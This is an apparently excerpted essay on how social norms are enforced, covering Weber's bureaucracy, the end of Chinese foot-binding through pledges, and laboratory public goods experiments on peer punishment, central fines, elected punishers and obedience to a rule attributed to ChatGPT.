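In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, the sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of bureaucracy, the kind of organisation such officials work in. He describes a hierarchy of trained, salaried officials who work from written files and apply general rules without regard to who is in front of them. He thought a bureaucracy came closer to its ideal the more completely its officials kept love, hatred and other personal feelings out of their work. He also discusses a picture of the modern judge as an automaton that takes in documents and a fee and returns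 a verdict with reasons read off from the legal code. Lawyers hated this picture, and Weber suspected this was because a thoroughly bureaucratic legal system would come fairly close to it.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that in small communities, people who saw an act up close shared a sense of whether it broke a norm and seldom needed to put it into words. Modern societies, he says, mix people from many backgrounds, so they state norms explicitly and apply them to descriptions of acts that outsiders can verify. This leaves out details that only close observers could perceive, and with them much of what generations of trial and error had built into the norms. Hanson allows that merging many local norms can also cancel out local mistakes, if the communities faced similar conditions. *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms* contrasts judges, who try to be consistent with earlier decisions,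 with people who produce norms, who are more easily swayed by their sense of justice. Norms are therefore fuzzier than legal doctrine and harder to write down.

For example, an official report on Brennan's hay would have recorded the tonnage, the date and the missing fence. It would probably have left out that he felt partly to blame, and it could hardly have put a value on his wish to have a difficult neighbour owe him something.

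Hanson also thinks that ordinary people have become worse enforcers. He argues that they show outrage over contested norms to signal which side they are on, and neglect the norms that everybody shares. Drivers, for example, have a norm against cutting into a line of cars, but also a norm against doing anything about it. He presents this as plausible and gives no data. He judges norms by whether they help a culture survive, which they can do while making its members miserable. But if he is even partly right, automated enforcement is replacing human enforcement that had already weakened, and a comparison with Shasta County makes human enforcement look better than it now is.

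People gained a great deal from the move to officials. Anomaly and Brennan, in *Social Norms, the Invisible Hand, and the Law*, observe that both norms and laws can oppress or empower people. A widow who wanted to remarry was better off if a constable would disperse the crowd. A newcomer with no friends to swear for her had a better chance before a judge who had to hear evidence. Victims who can call the police also have less reason to take revenge and start a feud, though it's hard to say how much the police themselves reduced violence. By the usual estimates, homicide in England fell more than tenfold between the late Middle Ages and 1900, and most of that fall came before the Metropolitan Police was founded in 1829.

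When enforcement moved to officials, it lost context, forgiveness and local revision. A rancher could accept an apology and forget the matter, but a conviction stays on file after everyone has stopped being angry. Villagers who tired of a custom could stop enforcing it among themselves, whereas a statute applied to them until Parliament changed it or officials stopped enforcing it. Communities weren't always forgiving, as when Abūn's colleagues kept their distance after he had cleared his name.

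### Foot-binding and the pledge

Foot-binding is a serious counterexample to the idea that human enforcement keeps norms in line with human interests. For centuries, when their daughters were about six to eight, Chinese mothers bent the girls' toes under the foot and bandaged them day and night to produce a foot about four inches long. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) cites an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died. The custom was normal by the Ming dynasty, which began in 1368. Some families who thought it useless still bound their daughters' feet because they believed that a daughter with natural feet couldn't make a proper marriage.

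When a family left its daughter's feet unbound, a young man's parents simply chose another bride, and nobody had to rebuke the family. Mackie, in *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices*, describes binding as a requirement of marriageability. The sanction took almost no effort and suited the people who imposed it, much like a merchant's refusal to hire a cheat. So the first step in the argument, that enforcement burdens people and they therefore choose what to enforce, fails here. Sanctions this easy to impose can sustain a norm for a very long time without any machine.

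The Manchu rulers of China tried to abolish footbinding by edict in 1665, with intimidating penalties, and again in 1847, but these attempts failed too. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise mattered as much as the first because it meant unbound girls would have husbands. Larger societies followed in the 1890s, one of which eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919, according to figures Mackie cites.

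Mackie explains the speed with a diagram, and some invented numbers can show how it works. Suppose that $n$ of the other 100 families in a marriage market have given up binding. The two choices are then worth

$$\text{binding: } 0.05\,n \qquad \text{natural feet: } 0.15\,n - 3$$

A family that stops binding alone loses 3, so none does. If about 20 stop together, each is as well off as when everyone was binding, and a bigger group would gain. But until 30 have stopped, any one of them would do better by going back to binding. A public pledge helps at this stage because breaking it would damage the family's honour. The societies also taught people about the harm and told them that the rest of the world didn't bind women's feet. If this raises the value of natural feet by 1.5, the tipping point falls from 30 families to 15. The 20 who have pledged are already past it, so every other family now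 does better by stopping too.

Mackie reports in a footnote a rival explanation from the anthropologist Hill Gates. She argued that girls with bound feet could still spin and weave at home, and that the custom declined when cheap factory cloth made that work worthless. Her respondents almost never remembered any campaign against binding. Mackie replies that the two accounts complement each other and that the societies could have influenced rural families indirectly. His theory has some later support. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal who knew nothing of his article had come up with the same kind of pledge to end female genital cutting, and that the pledge was spreading.

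If the pledges did matter, families ended foot-binding by jointly changing what they would accept in a daughter-in-law, without needing a ruler's permission. Automated enforcement takes away that power. But families did not use it for centuries, and the small girls whose feet were bound had no say. An automated enforcer might have ended foot-binding in 1665 if it had served the Manchu court, but it could have fined every family that signed a pledge if it had served the custom's defenders.

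### Which checks on officials still apply to software

Police officers and clerks came from the population whose norms they enforced. Their relatives lived under the same rules, and they heard the complaints at home. Software keeps applying the standards in its training examples until its operator supplies new ones, and the people who choose the examples may live far from anyone the rule affects.

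Officials could also refuse or bend their orders. In Shasta County, a rancher told a law enforcement official that he meant to castrate a neighbour's trespassing bull, and the official promised to have "deaf ears". The county's animal control officer relied on phone calls and warnings, and in most years he impounded no cattle. Engineers can build some leniency into software, for instance by excusing first offences, but the operator can remove it without persuading any officer to be stricter.

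This discretion can also do harm. Sheriffs and juries in the American South used it when they declined to act against lynch mobs, whose victims would have been safer with officials who applied the law mechanically. Officials also refuse orders less often than the argument about human enforcement might suggest. Weber observed that a well-organised bureaucracy will keep working for anyone who gains control of it, even an enemy occupying the country.

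Lawmakers can keep courts and voters as checks. A judge can review a decision made by software, and stored inputs and settings may be better evidence than a constable's memory. But the person affected needs a legal right to challenge the decision, and the operator has to disclose enough to make a challenge possible. Voters can remove a government that uses a bad system, but they can constrain the managers of a private company only through legislation.

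Automation therefore damages informal checks the most. After police forces were introduced, neighbours could still choose whether to report anything. Automation threatens that check too, because software can act without a complaint.

### Selected cases and tangled causes

The surviving records probably give a distorted picture of communal enforcement. A charivari was more likely to enter the archives if somebody sued or died, and neighbours who let something pass left no record. The Maghribi letters survive because people deposited them, unsystematically, in a synagogue near Cairo. Ellickson chose an area where people had recently fought over range laws, and he sought out those who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or joined in the politics. He admits that cooperative people were probably overrepresented among them. Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, studied disputes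 over straying animals in British-settled lands from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, and considers Ellickson's model of rational neighbours flawed.

Other social conditions also changed each time enforcement moved from neighbours to officials. London got its police while it was growing fast, and people in a large city would have known fewer of their neighbours even without the police. Foot-binding ended amid foreign pressure, factory competition and a revolution. Mackie argues against modernisation as the cause because Chinese marriage customs changed later and much more slowly, but this doesn't rule out the decline of home weaving as a cause. The new Nationalist government's 1912 ban on foot-binding succeeded in many places where the Manchu edicts had failed, but leading opinion had already turned against binding by then, so nobody can tell how much the officials contributed.

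## Laboratory experiments on people punishing people

Experimenters can run the same game with and without punishment and compare what the players do. Nobody can do that with a historical case such as the creation of London's police force in 1829. The games are artificial, but they show whether people will pay to sanction each other and whether the group ends up better off when they do.

### Paying to fine free riders

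Fehr and Gächter ran their public goods game with 112 students in Zurich in 1996. Each student played ten rounds with the punishment stage and ten without. Some stayed with the same three people throughout, while the computer put the rest into new groups every round. The computer also shuffled the list of the other members' contributions, so players couldn't build a reputation or punish someone for what she did in an earlier round.

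If all players cared only about money, and knew this about each other, nobody would pay to punish, so nobody would contribute either. But the students who changed groups every round contributed 58% of their tokens on average when they could punish, at least twice as much as when they couldn't. Without punishment, contributions fell close to zero over the ten rounds. Players also fined free riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below those of the cooperators. The results were much the same in separate sessions where no two players met twice.

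Further experiments that the two economists published in 2002 suggest that people punish free riders because they feel negative emotions towards them. This fits the first step of the argument about human enforcement, since these players paid to enforce a norm because its violation bothered them.

Higher contributions don't necessarily make a group richer. In the earlier example of three contributors and one free rider, a contributor pays 4 tokens to take 13.2 from the free rider, so the fine destroys 17.2 tokens. If it persuades the free rider to contribute everything from then on, the group gains 12 tokens a round. The group therefore recovers its loss only after a second round of full contributions, and a group that needs several fines takes longer.

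Fehr and Williams (2018) point out in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* that losses from punishment in the original Zurich experiment were on average as large as the gains from cooperation. They also cite another ten-round experiment, by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, in which players would have been better off in every round without the power to punish.

### Fines for generous players

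Players sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play a public goods game. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each token spent on punishment removed three from the target. In every city, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the paper calls antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat, and in some cities players punished generous members as harshly as free riders.

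Revenge explains part of this. Players who had been fined in one round tended to fine high contributors in the next. They didn't know who had fined them, but they could guess it was one of those contributors.

With punishment available, average contributions ranged across cities from 29% to 90% of the tokens. Contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common, and in some cities fines didn't make free riders contribute more. One likely reason is that people who may be fined no matter how much they give have less to gain from giving more. An automated enforcer that too often penalizes people who followed the norm creates the same problem.

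Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. This correlation, based on only 16 groups of students, can't establish causation. The students were similar in age and class, which makes the cities easier to compare but means the students don't represent their countries. Still, the experiment shows that people's choices about whom to sanction can reflect a grudge as easily as a shared interest. Most earlier experiments took place in the kind of city where antisocial punishment is rare, so they gave too favourable a picture of peer punishment.

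### One game in 360 versions

Economists had found that punishment raised earnings in some games and lowered them in others. Since each team used its own rules, it was hard to tell which differences mattered. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) varied 14 features of the game at once.

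Groups of 2 to 20 players played 1 to 30 rounds. In some games players could contribute any amount, and in others they had to give everything or nothing. Their money started either in their own account or in the common fund, from which they could withdraw it. Each coin in the fund paid every player between 0.06 and 0.7 coins. The researchers also varied whether players had a chat window, saw each other's earnings, learned who had punished or rewarded them, and knew how many rounds were left. Finally, they varied whether players could punish or reward each other, what a unit of either cost, how much a punishment took away, and how much a reward gave.

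The researchers paired each condition that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical one that did not. Across all 360 conditions, 7,100 people recruited online made 147,618 decisions, 15,471 of them punishments. The researchers first ran 320 conditions about once each to look for patterns, then ran 40 new ones, mostly around ten times each, to test those patterns.

To compare games with different stakes, they measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation a group kept. If $E$ is what the group earned, $E_0$ what it would have earned if nobody had contributed, and $E_1$ what it would have earned if everybody had contributed everything and nobody had punished, then

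$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{E - E_0}{E_1 - E_0}$$

The group with one free rider scores 0.75 before the fine and 0.39 after it. The score falls in that round even if the fine works, because any benefit comes later.

In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the money but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In the second wave, contributions rose by a similar amount and efficiency fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, which could just about be chance. The effect on efficiency varied widely between versions of the game, from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. The loss is the more reliable figure because it appeared in both waves, while the biggest gain in the second wave, where the researchers repeated each game, was 29%.

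Alsobay and colleagues then trained a statistical model on the first wave to predict how well groups would do with punishment in the second. It explained about half of the variation. None of the 553 people who attempted the same predictions did better, and the 53 academics among them did no better than the rest. The researchers scrambled the model's input features one at a time to see which ones it relied on. Scrambling which groups could chat increased the prediction error by 60%, compared with 18% for the next most important feature, whether the money started in the common fund. Their claim that communication matters three times as much as any other factor refers to these increases in error, not to groups' earnings. The model did, however, consistently predict better results from punishment when players could talk.

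Longer games improved the results of punishment only when groups could talk, and the improvement was smaller when players could see what everybody earned. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players may lose the will to punish when they see that people who don't punish earn more, which would be second-order free riding.

How much a fine costs the punisher and how much it takes from the person punished, the features researchers had studied most, barely helped to predict outcomes. The paper acknowledges that this may be a fault of its model. If the finding holds, making sanctions cheaper would do little by itself to make a group better off. This matters for automation because software mainly makes sanctions cheaper and more certain. But no version of the game had free or automatic fines, so it provides only indirect evidence about enforcement by machines.

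The experiment also does not show what players gained from talking. They may have agreed on how much to contribute or whom to fine, or they may have come to like each other.

### Agreeing on a number first

Fehr and Williams isolated one function of talking, letting a group state its norm. In their main experiment, also in Zurich, 128 people played in groups of up to twelve. Before each of 20 rounds, every player chose which of four sets of rules to play under. One had no punishment, and another had ordinary peer punishment. The third also had peer punishment, but each player first answered a private question about how much everyone ought to contribute. The computer showed the group the average answer, which nobody had to follow. In the fourth, players answered the same question and elected one member to do all the punishing.

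Hardly anyone chose ordinary peer punishment, which economists had been studying for almost two decades. After a few rounds, about 45% of players had settled on peer punishment with the question, and most of the others had settled on the elected punisher. When players answered the question first, they contributed about 90% of their tokens from the start and soon nearly all of them, with little need for fines.

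In another treatment, the researchers removed the question from every set of rules. By the last five rounds, only about 30% of players were choosing peer punishment. Players who chose it contributed significantly less over the first twelve rounds than players who had answered the question, and their groups kept less of the possible gain. Removing the question affected groups with an elected punisher only briefly. Since players still chose their own rules, part of the difference may be due to who chose which rules, so the question's effect may be somewhat smaller than the measured difference.

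Fehr and Williams cite an earlier experiment in which the same question had no effect when players couldn't punish. It seems that people ignore a stated standard when nobody can punish them, and that punishment wastes a good deal of money if no standard has been stated. This is more direct evidence than the chat results that a norm depends on agreement as well as punishment.

The players barely negotiated, however. Each typed one number, and the computer averaged them. Nobody argued, made a concession or explained why she couldn't pay. The benefit may have come from knowing what the others expected, as Bicchieri's account of norms would predict. A company that publishes its rules also tells people what to expect. But the players in Zurich set the number themselves, and Fehr and Williams had no treatment in which somebody else set it, so they couldn't tell whether that made a difference.

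### Punishing to look trustworthy

Anger at being exploited doesn't easily explain third-party punishment. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, propose that third-party punishers can benefit because punishing makes others want to deal with them. In their model, people choose partners without knowing which candidates are trustworthy, but they can see which ones punish selfish behaviour. Trustworthy candidates are those who benefit from cooperating when somebody trusts them, while the others do better by cheating.

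Punishing is evidence that a person is trustworthy only if trustworthy people usually lose less by doing it than others do. Jordan and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, whatever makes honesty worthwhile also tends to make protecting others worthwhile. For example, a shopkeeper who depends on regular customers gains by treating them fairly, and if she confronts someone who has cheated one of them, the customer may return the favour. A swindler who is leaving town tomorrow gains from neither. Second, trustworthy people attract more partners, who can protect them from retaliation or join in the punishment.

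To see how the signal works with invented numbers, take 100 trustworthy people and 100 cheats. Someone who chooses a trustworthy partner gains 1 and someone who chooses a cheat loses 2, so it makes sense to choose a person only if she is more than two-thirds likely to be trustworthy. Suppose that 60 of the trustworthy people and 10 of the cheats lose little by punishing. If only these 70 punish, a punisher is 86% likely to be trustworthy and gets chosen, while someone who doesn't punish is only 31% likely to be trustworthy and gets avoided. The 70 therefore gain by punishing, but everyone else would lose more by punishing than they would gain by being chosen.

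Suppose people can also show their character by helping somebody, which is easy for 90 of the trustworthy people and 10 of the cheats. If, within each group, finding it easy to help is unrelated to finding it easy to punish, 6 trustworthy people and 9 cheats will punish but not help. Someone who does this has only a 40% chance of being trustworthy, so partners now turn her down. Another 36 trustworthy people and 9 cheats will help but not punish. Someone in this group has an 80% chance of being trustworthy, so partners accept her. Partners then look only at who helps, and punishing no longer improves anyone's reputation.

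Jordan and colleagues tested this online with about 1,200 pairs of players. One player in each pair first had a chance to pay to punish a selfish stranger, to share money with a stranger, or to do both. The other player saw what she had done and decided how much money to entrust to her. The experimenters tripled that amount, and she could return as much of it as she liked.

When punishing was the only signal available, 41% of people punished. Players entrusted punishers with 16 percentage points more of their money than non-punishers, and punishers returned 8 points more. When helping was also possible, only 30% punished, the extra trust fell to 4 points, and punishers were no more trustworthy than non-punishers. Whether or not punishing was an option, about four in five people helped, and helpers received nearly 40 points more trust than non-helpers.

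Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, also found that punishment was a more ambiguous signal than help, even though each of their participants could only punish or only help. Bystanders choosing between two people who had spent different amounts on helping a victim picked the one who had spent more in 63 of 65 cases. When the two had spent different amounts on punishing an offender, bystanders picked the one who had spent more in 36 of 56 cases. People who spent more on punishment were more trustworthy, but someone who punishes may also be spiteful, and bystanders seem to have allowed for that. People who spent nothing on punishment were also more trustworthy than people who spent nothing on help.

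This last result bears on Boyd and Richerson's model, in which a norm can survive because members who don't punish violators are punished too. Bystanders in this experiment didn't fine anybody, but they often chose the person who had punished less, so failing to punish may not hurt someone's reputation much. The evidence is fairly weak because about half of the bystanders got at least one comprehension question wrong, and the predictions weren't registered in advance.

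If the signalling account is right, people sometimes rebuke an offender mainly to be seen doing it. Rebukes for breaking a norm are then weaker evidence that people want the norm. Software has no personal reputation to build, so users can't learn from its sanctions which of the people around them would treat them fairly. This loss may be small where people can also show their fairness by helping each other.

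### Disapproval without a fine

People also punish to tell somebody what they think. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people reject low offers, giving up money to make the proposer lose more. In a 2005 experiment, the economists Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser let the second player send the proposer a written message with her decision. Players who could write were much less likely to reject low offers, and some of them seem to have been satisfied with sending an angry note instead.

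In a public goods game run by David Masclet and three colleagues (2003), players could give each other points to express disapproval. In one version each point reduced the target's income, while in another the points had no effect on anyone's money. Contributions rose by about the same amount in both versions at first, but in later rounds they were higher when the points carried a fine. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that fines may likewise work partly through shame, and that people in the 16 cities they studied may have differed in how ashamed a fine made them feel.

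Neither experiment involved software, so applying their results to automated sanctions is an inference. The target of a disapproval point that costs nobody anything can still learn that she broke a norm she may not have known about, and that somebody minded. If several people send one, she learns roughly how many minded, but not how strongly, because a person who barely cares can send a point as easily as one who is furious. In Jordan and colleagues' model, a signal that is equally easy for everyone to send also reveals nothing about the sender's character.

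Someone who receives an automatic notice can learn which rule she broke, perhaps more clearly than she would from an irritated neighbour, but not whether any user minded. If shame depends on knowing that somebody minded, the notice should affect her less than the same words from a person, and its effect should come mostly from the penalty attached to it.

### Enforcing a norm one doesn't hold

A rebuke can also give a false impression of what people want. In the simulation in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, agents who opposed a norm pressed others to follow it so that their own compliance would look genuine. Two of the sociologists behind the simulation, Robb Willer and Michael Macy, worked with Ko Kuwabara on *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), which looked for the same behaviour in people. Participants tasted wines or judged an academic text. Some went along with the group's opinion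 because of social pressure, then publicly criticised the one person who had disagreed. In a third study, observers took such criticism as a sign that the critic really supported the norm.

People can therefore mistake each other's enforcement of a norm for support of it, which counts against the idea that human enforcement reflects what people care about. But the participants had little chance to discuss their views with each other, and the experiments don't show how long such a norm would last among people who could talk in private.

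### What short games among strangers leave out

The public goods game has a useful norm built into it, since everybody gains if everybody contributes. None of these experiments tested whether people stop enforcing a norm that has outlived its purpose, so they can't directly show whether norms with little support lapse. The wine tasting came closest, but it tested whether people would enforce a norm they didn't believe in, and it was too short to show whether they would tire of doing so.

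Most of the sanctions were also unlike those outside the laboratory. Players could take money from somebody, but they couldn't gossip about her or accept an apology. Fehr and Gächter removed reputations to see whether people would punish with no prospect of gaining from it. This makes their evidence about motives stronger but the game less like Shasta County, where neighbours dealt with each other for years. The longest game Alsobay and colleagues ran had 30 rounds, with 45 seconds for each stage.

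The players were mostly students or people doing paid tasks online. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same game with different populations, while Alsobay and colleagues varied the game within one population. They note that research has hardly explored how population and game design interact, so chat might do less to make punishment effective in a city where players punish out of revenge.

In most of the games, dissatisfied players also could not go elsewhere. Fehr and Williams let players switch to different rules for free before every round, and players soon abandoned the rules that worked badly. Leaving an online service can be harder, because a user may have to leave friends behind.

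## Experiments in which an authority or a machine sets or enforces the rule

In most of the games described so far, players chose whom to punish. Software that detects and penalises violations does this job for them, and they may become unwilling to do it themselves. If so, they would depend on the software even for norms they value, because they would not rebuke each other for violations it misses or take over if its operator switched it off.

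### Fines from a computer

Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, in *From good institutions to good norms* (2017), asked 707 Americans how much confidence they had in the police and the courts. Participants also played two short games. In one, they divided 30 cents between themselves and a stranger. In the other, they learned that one player had taken 15 cents from another, and they could spend up to 15 cents of their own to punish the taker, who lost two cents for each cent they spent.

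People with more confidence in the police and courts gave away slightly more, and the same pattern appeared among another 1,705 people. But confidence was almost unrelated to how much people spent on punishing. These correlations are weak evidence, since confidence explained less than 1% of the variation in giving, and people who trust the police may differ from others in many ways.

The second study was an experiment in which 516 people, in groups of three, played ten rounds of a public goods game. In most groups, the computer inspected each player's contribution with a fixed probability between 5% and 20%. If it found that she had given less than all of her 140 points, it fined her 1.5 points for every point withheld. Even at 20%, the expected fine was only 0.3 points for each point withheld, while withholding it gained her at least 0.5, so someone who cared only about money would still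 have given nothing. Yet players under inspection contributed about 83% of their points, compared with 46% in groups without inspections. A 5% chance of inspection worked as well as a 20% chance.

Everyone then played the two short games with new partners, without inspections. Players who had been through inspections gave away 32% of their money, compared with 25% for the rest. They spent about 28% on punishing a selfish stranger, compared with about 25%, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error allows for a fall in punishing of at most about four percentage points, so a few rounds of central fines did not noticeably discourage people from punishing strangers.

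Stagnaro and colleagues had expected inspections to change giving but not punishing. They argue that people make a habit of whatever usually benefits them and keep to it even where it doesn't. Inspections made contributing more rewarding but gave players no practice in punishing. In an earlier experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand, by contrast, players who had more reason to cooperate because they were likely to meet the same partner again were later more willing to punish selfish strangers. Holding each other to account may therefore prepare people to enforce norms in a way that central fines don't, though the two experiments differed too much for a firm comparison.

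The inspections resemble automated enforcement fairly closely, since no person decided whom to inspect or how much to take. But players couldn't punish each other while the inspections were running, so the experiment can't show whether people leave enforcement to a machine when they could also do it themselves.

### Rewards that make peers more lenient

Fuster and Meier (2010), in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, did use both kinds of enforcement at once, although their central authority gave rewards instead of fines. At Harvard, 136 people, nearly all undergraduates, played in groups of four with the same basic payoffs as Fehr and Gächter's students in Zurich. In some groups, each token a player contributed also earned them a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 20 tokens. A ticket was worth 0.2 tokens on average, so contributing a token cost a player 0.4 tokens instead of 0.6.

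The tickets raised contributions substantially when players could not punish each other, but not when they could. In groups with tickets, players punished free riders less harshly for the same shortfall, and free riders raised their contributions less for each punishment point they received.

The earlier example of three full contributors and one free rider suggests why. Without tickets, the contributors end with 24 tokens each and the free rider with 44. With tickets, each contributor can expect another 4 tokens, which may leave her less angry. The free rider goes without those 4 tokens and may feel that she has already paid for keeping her money. Fuster and Meier proposed both explanations before presenting their results, but they didn't measure anger or guilt directly.

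The tickets did no overall harm, because players saved about as much on punishment as the experimenters spent on prizes. If only a group's earnings matter, replacing some peer punishment with a central incentive may be no loss. It could still be a loss for social norms, because the group would then rely more on whoever paid for the tickets.

An automatic fine might make peers more lenient in the same way, since people who see that the software has fined an offender have less reason to be angry with her. But unlike a lottery ticket, a fine marks the act as wrong, which could encourage people to object. This experiment had only 34 groups and no fine, so it can't show which effect would be stronger.

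### The day-care fine

The best-known example of a central penalty that backfired comes from day-care centres in Israel, where parents who collected their children late forced staff to stay on. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found that parents came late more often after centres introduced a fine for lateness. In Stagnaro and colleagues' explanation, parents had tried to be on time out of consideration for the staff, and the fine made lateness look like a service they were buying. Lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

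Psychologists and economists call this crowding out, which means that an outside incentive weakens a motive people already had. The persistence matters most for automated enforcement, because an operator may not be able to restore people's consideration for others by removing the penalty. Users of an online service might likewise come to see a two-day suspension as a fair exchange for an insult, and go on insulting people if the service stopped suspending them.

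But the parents weren't policing each other, so the study is about why people comply, not why they enforce. Fines don't generally have this effect, either. Fuster and Meier note that in most earlier studies only small incentives reduced good behaviour overall. Yet in the experiment in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, fines too small to make cooperation profitable still increased it, possibly because they drew attention to misbehaviour. The inspections in Stagnaro and colleagues' second study were also too weak to make contributing profitable, yet contributions nearly doubled.

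Central enforcement can improve behaviour it doesn't cover. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs*, had groups of four play two identical public goods games side by side for 20 rounds. In some groups, one of the games had a minimum contribution, and anyone who gave less lost all their income from that game for the round. Contributions rose in the game with the rule, and rose 30 to 40% as much in the game without it. Afterwards, players who had experienced the rule expected more of other people and were more willing to match what others gave, even when dealing with strangers.

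A central penalty doesn't necessarily teach people to behave well only when someone is checking. The day-care parents learned something like that, but players in the laboratory mostly learned the opposite. One possible reason is that parents could pay the fine and keep arriving late, whereas a player who lost her entire income for the round got nothing in return. Engl and colleagues did not let players punish each other, so their result can't show whether the rule made anyone less willing to confront a free rider.

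### Whether an elected punisher works better

Engl and colleagues also tested whether it matters that people choose a rule themselves. In some groups, the experimenters set the minimum at all 20 tokens. In others, each player voted for a minimum and the lowest vote applied. The minimums under voting rose over time, and contributions in the unregulated game rose with them. Contributions in the unregulated game also rose when the researchers imposed the same rising minimums on groups that had no vote, so the gradual tightening of the rule seems to have mattered more than the vote.

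Users of an online service rarely vote on its rules, but some communities choose who enforces them. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman published an experiment in 2011 in which 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives played a public goods game where only one person, the monitor, could punish. F1000's *Legitimate authority?* reports that farmers contributed more when a randomly chosen monitor could punish than when nobody could, and most when they had elected the monitor by secret ballot.

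Elected monitors punished much like randomly chosen ones, so fear of heavier fines doesn't explain the difference. Farmers may have thought an elected monitor had more right to punish them. Researchers call this perceived legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to decide and ought to be obeyed. However, according to F1000, the winners were disproportionately male, locally born, better educated and richer, so the elections may have given formal power to people who already had influence.

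Other researchers have not found that election helps. Castillo and Hamman (2020), in *Political Accountability and Democratic Institutions*, ran a similar game with 435 students in Ecuador, in groups of five. A small tax on every player paid for the punishment, and one member decided how to use it. Some groups elected this member after seeing how much everyone had contributed in earlier rounds. In the others, the computer usually picked the highest contributor, because voters in earlier experiments had tended to choose such people. This separates the effect of voting from the effect of getting a better punisher.

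The power to punish raised contributions, but elected punishers did no better than appointed ones. Castillo and Hamman cite two earlier experiments with the same result. The experiment had only about 20 groups in each version, so it could have missed a modest advantage from election. Election may also matter more to farmers who share a cooperative and will keep dealing with the winner than to students who don't know whom they elected.

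Repeated elections did change how the punishers behaved. Nobody could fine the punisher, so she had a strong incentive to keep her money while making everyone else contribute, and most punishers largely did so. Only elected punishers who faced another vote every three rounds contributed as much as the other members, while those whom the computer reappointed or replaced on the same schedule showed no such restraint. This supports making enforcers answerable to the people they sanction, even if it doesn't change how much those people contribute. The operator of an automated system is like a punisher who never faces a vote, though users may be able to discipline it by leaving.

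*Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* reports an experiment in which punishing a whole group for some members' misbehaviour increased cooperation when the members had taken part in setting up the arrangement. In effect, they had agreed to the punishment in advance. Clicking "accept" on a company's terms is a much weaker form of agreement, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would be enough to have this effect.

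### One punisher or many

Central enforcement might still be worthwhile if it prevented the abuses of peer punishment, such as the fines that Herrmann and colleagues saw players impose on generous members. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, compared groups in which everyone could punish with groups in which only one member could. They also varied how accurately players could see what others had contributed. Players often punished cooperators when everyone could punish, but single punishers rarely did. Still, single punishers didn't get their groups to cooperate more.

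Both arrangements led to similar overall results when players had accurate information and when the information was almost worthless. When accuracy was in between, peer punishment escalated and wasted a lot of money, but it also kept cooperation going for longer. Earlier research that Fischer and colleagues review is also mixed. In two experiments, groups contributed more when all members could punish. In a third, contributions were about the same either way, but peer punishment was more wasteful.

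Fischer and colleagues point out that results vary a good deal between groups with a single punisher, because each group depends on that person's willingness to pay to punish. Software would remove this source of variation, because it gives up nothing of its own when it imposes a fine.

Concentrating the power to punish prevents revenge between players, but mistakes can still happen when information is poor. Software can't remove this problem, since a classifier can mistake a joke for an insult.

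### Obeying a rule that ChatGPT chose

None of these authorities was an AI system. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people are less likely to obey a rule if they believe a machine made it. In December 2025, they recruited 977 Americans through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies, and gave them the "coins task".

A participant sees 20 coins on her screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappears every second until she presses a button, and she keeps whatever is left. Under a rule in the instructions, she should press the button only after a minus sign on the screen changes to a plus sign. The change comes after 12 seconds, so obeying the rule costs her \$1.20 of a possible \$2. Breaking it carries no penalty and harms nobody.

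The researchers told about half of the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the rest that another Prolific user had. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the other group, although the researchers had expected people to obey the human more often. Samples of this size can't rule out a true difference of about six percentage points either way. The two groups also had similar beliefs about how many others would obey and how strongly others would disapprove of breaking the rule.

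Suri and colleagues also measured how close participants felt to the rule setter. Each participant adjusted the overlap between two circles, one for herself and one for the rule setter, on a scale from 1 to 11. The average was 5.7 for a fellow Prolific user and 3.9 for ChatGPT. Participants who felt closer to the rule setter, whether it was a person or ChatGPT, more strongly expected others to obey the rule and to approve of obeying it. They were also more willing to follow the rule themselves at a given level of support from others. These findings are correlational, and people who generally like to fit in might score high on all these measures.

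If closeness strongly affected obedience, participants should have followed the rule from ChatGPT less often, because they felt less close to it. One explanation for why they didn't is that many people respect rules regardless of who makes them. Another is that participants saw the researchers, who had put the rule in the instructions, as the real authority. Participants did notice the difference in origin, since those with the human rule were much more likely to agree that it felt as if it came from a real person. That doesn't show they thought a rule's force depends on its source.

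To find a person who had actually chosen the rule, the researchers had earlier asked 291 Prolific users whether they would impose it. Only 28% said yes, yet nearly two-thirds of the people who faced the rule obeyed it, at their own expense and with nobody enforcing it. ChatGPT chose the rule in 45 of 100 separate chats.

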